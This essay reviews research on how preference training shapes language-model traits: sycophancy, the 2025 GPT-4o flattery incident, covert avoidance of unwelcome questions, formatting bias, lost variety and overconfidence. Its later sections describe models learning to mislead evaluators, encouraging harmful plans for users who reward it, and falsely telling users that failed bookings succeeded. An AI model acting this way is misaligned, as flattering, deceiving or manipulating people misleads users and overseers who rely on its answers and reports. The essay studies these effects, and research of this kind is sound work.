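Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on trivia questions and common misconceptions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers from another model made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it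 was trained from.

The instructions may have affected the style of the answers too. If agreeing answers sounded warmer or more confident, some of their reward could have come from the wording. The experiment also used small public reward models, so the 30–40% figure may not apply to the larger private ones that companies use.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly, using an AI judge instead of human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model with a judge that either emphasised a value or favoured its opposite.

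After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The first figure was higher for all 20 values, and the average gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points. Values picked at random had no consistent effect. In this experiment, rewarding models for sounding supportive did produce sycophancy, but the effect was small even for values the team had chosen to produce it.

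### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

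OpenAI didn't publish the weights of these signals, but a small change in weights can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by one point and users' ratings raise it by two. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the ratings, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2 points.

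The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before release tracked sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. A model that had learned to please its users would naturally do well in that trial, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

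By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is a rare public account of approval ratings going wrong in a widely used product. It doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI published no test that removed the changes one at a time. The company believed that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it generally did.

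### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found that information about the user can increase sycophancy. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. Without any information about the user, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so sycophancy varies widely among commercial models.

Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about someone else made little difference. Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the people who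 most need it. The users were fictional and the messages deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations.

Models also agree too readily when giving personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model, sycophantic answers made participants less inclined to behave considerately towards others.

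Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which people demanded truthfulness of AI more often than any other quality. People can sincerely want the truth and still prefer flattery in a particular case, especially if they don't recognise it as flattery.

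Although people in the earlier experiment on recommendations were less willing to return to a service that catered to their momentary wants, people in this study were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with a count of returning users might therefore make sycophancy worse.

### Questions that models avoid

A model that can choose which question to answer can also avoid telling users unwelcome truths by choosing a different question. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) reported this behaviour in 20 models from ten providers and called it covert sycophancy. In each trial, a model saw two questions, chose one and had to answer it. Most of the questions came from Quora or imitated its style. The models had labelled 514 of them on 15 features, including how likely the asker was to find an honest answer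 unwelcome.

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and converted the results to Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. A high chance of an unwelcome answer lowered a question's score by 310 points. If two questions are otherwise alike, the probability of choosing the one with the unwelcome answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) = 0.14

or about one time in seven. The effect appeared in all 20 models. It was larger than the effect of a high risk of harm, which lowered the score by 120 points, but smaller than that of obscenity, at 463.

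Wang and colleagues suggest that preference training once made models praise users openly, and that the same tendency now takes a less obvious form. This is possible, but without base models for comparison, they couldn't tell whether preference training was responsible. Training models to avoid offence could have a similar effect. They adjusted for harm and obscenity, but the models often disagreed about how to label the questions.

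In an ordinary conversation, the user decides what to ask, so a model has little opportunity for this kind of avoidance. It could matter more when an AI agent decides which problems to investigate or which findings to report. Most tests of sycophancy would not detect it, because they measure only how models answer the questions they are given.

### Before and after preference training

Agreement could also come from earlier stages of training. Models first learn from internet text, which contains plenty of polite and supportive conversation. Developers then train them on examples of helpful answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores in per cent.

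| Test | Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way under challenge | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Flattering personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
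| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increases were in personal advice, between the base model and the end of instruction tuning. The final stage of OLMo 3's training rewarded answers that a program could check, yet it raised the model's tendency to echo opinions by 11.7 points, far more than preference training had. The base models' scores are less reliable, because these models often produce malformed answers and may change a correct answer through error rather than sycophancy.

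Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. On average, instruction and preference data produced it to a similar degree, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples. Within the preference data, though, preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than rejected ones in all three models.

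These results are good evidence that preference training doesn't create sycophancy from nothing. Human approval could still be a cause, because stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the instruction data. The small models could have inherited sycophancy from them, as Belyaev's foxes inherited traits that Canadian farmers had already selected. Nobody outside the companies concerned can check this, because the companies don't publish their training details.

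The measured effect of preference training also depends on the test. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions and then challenged its correct answers with short objections such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned them 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues had found an increase of only 3.3 percentage points in the same model. Their test used longer arguments, some with citations, and the model already abandoned most of its correct answers before preference training, which left less room for an increase. Both teams found that Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers slightly less often after preference training.

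Blank and colleagues traced much of the increase in OLMo 3 to how its developers had built half of the preference data. For each pair of answers, the developers had assumed, without comparing them, that the one from a large model, Qwen3-32B, was better than the one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model also gave way to users 22.5 times as often. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that training favoured the tiny model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

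The training pairs contained almost no sycophancy. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred answer never wrongly conceded. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the sycophancy. OLMo 3 had apparently learned to resemble the large model in general, including in how it responded to objections.

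This is a correlated response, and it is better supported than most side traits of tameness. Selection in opposite directions moved the trait in opposite directions, and the pattern held across 15 further training runs with different pairs of models. The ratio between the rates at which the two models in each pair gave way explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The researchers then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data with the same two Qwen models. Preference training on the original data had slightly reduced how often Tülu 3 gave way, but training on the new data more than doubled it.

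## Other traits that preference training strengthens or weakens

Sycophancy is one of many traits that change during post-training, the process that turns a base model into an assistant. Assistants also tend to write long, heavily formatted answers, overuse certain words and give much the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. Many studies compare only the base model with the finished assistant. Because preference training is only one stage of post-training, these comparisons can show that post-training changed a trait but not that people's approval changed it.

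### Length and formatting

On arena websites, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Like Sharma and colleagues, they fitted a Bradley-Terry formula with a weight for each feature of the answers, but also gave each model a score for its general appeal.

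The table gives the change in an answer's odds of winning when it leads by one standard deviation in a feature. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
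| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to contain bold text, headings and lists together. Longer answers had 8.3% better odds of winning, and answers with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8% better odds. These preferences are slight, since 11% better odds would raise a 50% chance of winning to only 52.6%.

Votes like these can't separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness, because longer answers may cover more. If users are selecting for completeness, length is a correlated response. The preference for longer answers also depends on the task. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators compared short role-play replies and had to justify every choice, and the longer reply won only 51% of the time.

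AI judges may favor formatted answers more strongly than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a small test in which two people chose between formatted and plain answers in 30 pairs. They chose the formatted one 57% of the time, which could easily be chance. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Developers who replace human raters with such judges could therefore strengthen a trait that people hardly care about.

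Public leaderboards began trying to adjust for style when LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, published a ranking that controlled for length, headings, bold text and lists. On hard prompts, the adjustment lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with a version of GPT-4o. The site, now called Arena, scores the difference in length between two answers in the same formula that scores the models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone, which moved Grok-3 down and the more subdued Claude 3.7 up. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

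In the French data, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking did not clearly match independent tests of ability any better, so the adjustment may remove differences in merit along with bias.

### Overused words

Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters could be responsible. They had the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The assistant used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, against 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one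 of these more often than the scientists who wrote the abstracts.

For the human test, Juzek and Ward had the assistant write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions with the most notorious words, such as "delve", and scored the rest by how heavily they used the other words on the list. They picked 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract that were nearly equal in length. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the high-scoring version.

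This design comes close to isolating direct reward, because the same model wrote both versions from the same keywords. But the result is less certain than the main test suggests, because that test treated all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, and its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, which leaves 50% within the margin of error.

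The preference is also small compared with the change in the model. It amounts to a reward advantage of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1 points. At τ = 0.1, this would multiply the odds of the favoured text by 2.6. An 80-fold rise, like that of "nuanced", would need a τ of about 0.02. "Nuanced" also fits the explanation worst, because participants chose the high-scoring versions that contained it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suspect that the word had begun to stand out.

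Some verbal habits may come from imitation rather than preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If the model learned to copy those stories before preference training began, the pattern is a founder effect.

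### Familiarity and variety

Raters may also favour writing that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. It measured how predictable each answer was to a base model, which has learned what text usually looks like. Raters found the more predictable answers more helpful, and the result was similar with a second base model. Predictable writing can be clearer, so part of this preference may be reasonable.

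*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what happens when a developer optimises for such a taste. Suppose an answer's reward is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability in the starting model. Putting this into the formula for the ideal result of preference training gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true quality/τ), where γ = 1 + α/τ

If raters prefer familiar answers, γ is greater than 1, and common answers become more likely relative to equally good rare ones. For example, suppose a model knows three equally funny jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α and τ are both 0.1, γ is 2 and the most common joke's share rises to 66%. If τ is 0.025 instead, γ is 5 and the share rises to 92%.

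A rater who compares two jokes can't see that thousands of other users will get the winner too, so ratings don't reward variety between answers. Variety can then decline, as in relaxed selection. Favouring some answers over others also usually narrows the range directly, just as a breeder who uses only a few sires loses genetic variety, and a taste for the familiar narrows it further.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety at each stage of training in the open model OLMo 3. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

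| Version of OLMo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Imitation removed more variety than preference training did in both versions that went through all three stages. The reasoning version had copied the answers of only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety early. The other version learned from a wider range of sources and had more variety left for preference training to remove.

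In other models, imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it, according to a study by Liu cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the examples. Preference training can clearly reduce it too, but how much of the total loss of variety it causes differs from model to model.

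OLMo 3's stories became more varied in wording even as their meanings converged. Voters in the French arena also favoured varied vocabulary, which they could see within a single answer. Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. Their disappearance accounted for 62% of the decline on one programming test, but only 17% on a test of following instructions.

Post-training can make models' writing more predictable, and AI judges could make this worse if post-training also taught them to prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found little sign of such a preference developing in two small model families. Post-training made one family's stories about 8% more predictable to an outside model and the other's about 24%, mostly at the imitation stage. But it barely changed how much the models preferred predictable stories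 when they judged the other family's work. It did make them more easily swayed by a story's length and by the order in which they saw the stories.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it much less so.

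A taste for the familiar could have this effect. If a model starts with a 70% probability for one answer and 30% for the other, a γ of 2 raises the 70% to 84%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. Rewarding accuracy alone can do the same. Suppose a right answer earns one point, so the two answers earn 0.7 and 0.3 points on average over many such questions. At τ = 0.25, optimisation raises the first answer's share to 92%. The model is right more often because it gives its best guess more consistently, but its probabilities no longer show how unsure it should be. The loss of calibration would then be a correlated response to selection for accuracy.

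Raters may directly reward a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive answers sounded and found that people were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive ones. Raters like these would reward confidence while believing they were rewarding accuracy. This experiment and the GPT-4 result involved models that are now old, so they are better evidence of how overconfidence can arise than of how common it is today.

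### Human-like behaviour and earlier values

Post-training also makes models worse at predicting what people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each participant's actual responses. Base models nearly always did better than their post-trained counterparts. The average gap for models trained to follow instructions was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

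Relaxed selection is only one possible explanation. The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where people make systematic mistakes that developers train assistants to avoid, so part of the change may come from selection against human behaviour. The study also didn't separate preference training from the other stages. A model fine-tuned on psychology experiments became better at predicting what people would do in new ones, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

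In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how further training affects a value that a model has already learned. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 programming examples. An AI judge scored the models' compassion on 30 English questions. In one, a farmer asks for help with wild horses trampling the pasture. The helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing and gave the costs. The programming-trained model also suggested culling, but mentioned fertility control, rehoming and the ethical drawbacks of a cull.

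The average score was 60% before this training, 36% after the helpfulness examples and 65% after the programming examples. Neither set encouraged compassion for animals, so if that omission alone had caused the drop, both copies' scores should have fallen. Helpfulness training may depend on many of the same parameters as moral advice, which would make the drop a correlated response. The model may also have become worse at answering questions in general, since its score on the control questions fell from 56% to 22%.

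These copies learned by imitation, but Seawell and colleagues trained two more with reinforcement learning, using reward models trained on human preferences. Compassion fell to 15% with helpfulness prompts and to 30% with programming prompts. Imitating programming examples had not lowered compassion, so the second result suggests that rewards based on human approval can erode a value even when the subject is unrelated. However, the two runs used different reward models, and no run used a reward unrelated to human preferences.

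Seawell and colleagues also reported that models trained on the helpfulness examples scored 25 points lower on general moral reasoning than models trained on the programming examples. That finding is shaky, because when they gave the models the same 67 English questions again in a multilingual test, the gap was only 3 points and not statistically significant.

### Warmth and factual errors

Training a model to be warm is the closest AI counterpart to breeding for tameness, because researchers can strengthen one friendly trait and see what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer tone while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, then tested them on factual questions.

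The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points, by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and by 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

The rewritten answers were supposed to be as accurate as the originals, so the extra errors look like a correlated response. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same answers. These models did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm and cold models differed in accuracy as well as warmth, just as the tame and fearful junglefowl differed in more than tameness.

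But the experiment did not include a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using 15,870 conversations and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that both teams used.

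| Test | After training on neutral answers | After training on warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the neutral answers reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models lost accuracy mainly because the training conversations were so unlike the tests. This doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models kept their accuracy, though those models were larger. The comparison is also imperfect because Shi and colleagues rewrote the warm answers but left the neutral ones as ChatGPT wrote them. If rewriting improved the answers in other ways, it could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth.

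Warmth seems to have a clearer effect on honesty under pressure. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and made every answer warm. Accuracy on the three factual tests changed by at most 3 points in any model. But all three models became more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and their honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points. When only the answers to emotional questions were warm and the rest were direct, firm or professional, honesty scores still fell by 6 and 8 points in two models but rose by 20 in the third.

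These models imitated warm answers that researchers had prepared, so none of this was preference training. Shi and colleagues instead trained one model by reinforcement learning, with a reward mainly for empathy. It became more empathetic, but its honesty and factual recall declined. This experiment comes closest to selection by approval, but it was a single run with one small model.

### What a control group must look like

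To find out what warmth does, researchers need copies of one model that differ only in the warmth of their training answers. The same writer should produce warm, cold and neutral versions of each answer, and someone should check that all three are equally accurate. Then

change in the warm model = change in the neutral model + effect of warmth

In Shi and colleagues' figures, the average change across the three tests in the table was −5.9. Warmth itself contributed +0.4, which is almost no effect, and everything else contributed −6.3. Researchers also need to train each version several times, because two runs can differ by chance, just as two lines of animals can drift apart.

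When people choose the answers, researchers also have to determine whether errors increase as a correlated response to selection for warmth or because raters reward them directly. Raters should therefore compare answers that are equally accurate and differ only in warmth, so that their choices don't directly reward errors. If a model trained on those choices still makes more errors than a control trained on the same pairs with the choices shuffled at random, the increase is a correlated response. Researchers could test whether raters reward errors directly by using a separate set of pairs in which the answers are equally warm but differ in accuracy.

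Ibrahim and colleagues' rewritten answers come close to the first part of this design, although they compared only a sample of 50 with the originals. None of the warmth studies used human choices in this way, so they can't show how much of a commercial assistant's inaccuracy comes from raters' preference for warmth.

### What users get in return

Post-training also makes models much more useful. An AI judge preferred stories by the two fully post-trained versions of OLMo 3 to the base model's in more than 97% of pairs. The version whose only post-training was reinforcement learning with checkable answers kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Trading variety for quality benefits someone who wants one good story, but may not benefit a teacher who asks for 30 different ones.

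A trait that is a fault in one setting can be useful in another. Few people want an assistant that repeats human reasoning errors, but a psychologist who uses a model to simulate patients wants human-like behaviour. Warmth matters to someone who is distressed, and in Shi and colleagues' first experiment, training for warmth raised all three models' scores for answers to mental-health questions, though one improved only slightly.

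Readers may also have good reasons to like formatting, since bold text helps someone find a step in a recipe. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text mattered much less in conversations of several turns than in single exchanges, while varied vocabulary mattered about as much in both. Bold text may appeal less to people as they read more closely, but the users who continued a conversation may also have had different tastes from the start.

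## Do models learn to influence the people who judge them?

A chatbot that helps a student with essays could get higher ratings from the student in several ways. It might please the student with praise, or mislead the student, for example by citing an invented source that the student has no time to check. It might also change the student, who might find ordinary criticism unbearable after a term of praise and rate it lower than before.

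Sycophancy and heavy formatting are well-documented ways that models please their judges. There is less evidence that models learn to mislead their judges or to change what those judges want, and much of it comes from simulated judges. Neither requires intention, just as a cat's purr can get it fed whether or not the cat intends it to.

### Misleading evaluators

The best-known study of models misleading their evaluators is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether a model had produced the work before or after preference training.

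| Task | Source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong work that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of human judgements on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after preference training, though it was barely more accurate. In the first row, their judgments after training were worse than chance. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote.

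In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the shortened text no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

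They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, it learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The truncation was less severe in the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problems, and they didn't retrain that model.

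The original evaluators' mistakes were real, so the study still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But it is no longer good evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect. The reward model couldn't check whether answers were correct, and the language model usually couldn't find the correct answer, so training could improve little except how persuasive the answers sounded. Something similar could happen with real raters if AI did work that they lacked the time or expertise to check. However, raters who can't verify answers may still reward correct ones if good reasoning is easier to follow than bad.

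### Learning from users' ratings

Unlike most paid raters, users who rate answers to their own questions also reveal something about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might do with this information. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models instructed to play users seeking support, advice, bookings or political discussion. The trained models often encouraged harmful plans when the user would reward encouragement. They also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, since the users couldn't see the error.

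In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful answers, while treating almost everyone else appropriately. Such a small group can matter because, in theory, the ideal result of preference training is defined separately for each prompt, however few people send similar ones. If a prompt shows what its author will reward, the model can give that answer often to that person alone. In practice, the model still needs enough examples to learn to distinguish these users from the rest.

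Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language showed no change in this model. Reading conversations at random wouldn't be reliable either, because a sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including nobody from the 2%.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful answers. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify such people, if they exist and are recognisable. Williams and colleagues also cited a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real evaluators, but Carroll's later work on that study has weakened this evidence.

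The models' written reasoning nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and sometimes described manipulating the user to that end. This isn't firm evidence of intention, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A user who wrongly believes a flight is booked will miss it whether or not the model's behaviour counts as deception.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real users' conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe signs.

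Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the model's advice, and those users often said they regretted it. Users may therefore rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

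Training on these ratings might have different effects from training on a company's reward model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited potentially harmful guidance and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This didn't change the rate of such guidance much, so selecting answers with the reward model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected for it.

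### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to compete for an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom chose between two messages and explained the choice. Training reinforced the messages that most of the characters preferred, and one of the two training methods also used their explanations. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the facts.

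The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against the untrained versions. Misleading or inflammatory content also became more common, though less consistently with a second audience, whose members were described by age, income and education instead of life stories.

| Content | Share before training, in the two models | Average relative change, first audience | Average relative change, second audience |
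|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% and 2.3% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% and 23.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Figures in campaign statements that the source didn't contain | 5.7% and 5.1% | +25% | 0% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% and 1.0% | +22% | −6% |
| Figures in posts that the source didn't contain | 1.7% and 7.8% | +71% | +9% |

The percentage increases are large partly because the content was rare to begin with. The largest, 189%, was a rise in invented figures from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts. Training made invented figures less common in the other model's posts, and the +71% in the table is the average of the two results.

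El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes could come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience preferred. The experiment also doesn't show that audiences liked the false claims themselves. A pitch with more specific details may sell better, and a model that adds details will sometimes add false ones. In that case, the falsehoods would be a correlated response to selection for detail.

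Real people judged only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it had won in simulation. Only 38 people made these choices, so the result is less certain than one based on 925 independent choices. It supports using simulated shoppers to predict sales, but doesn't show how voters or social media users would respond. Real buyers can also return a product that doesn't match its description, and a seller who depends on reviews may lose by misleading buyers.

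*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study with real people, found a similar trade-off in politics. It tested 19 models on 76,977 participants. Training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive. Methods that increased persuasiveness also made the models' claims less accurate. The persuasive models persuaded people by supplying a lot of information, so here too the errors may have been a correlated response. But the researchers set out to make the models persuasive, and changing someone's mind about a policy won't necessarily change how they rate chatbots.

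### Changing what people want

In 2025 OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. If such conversations change what people want from AI, they could also change the ratings used to train later models.

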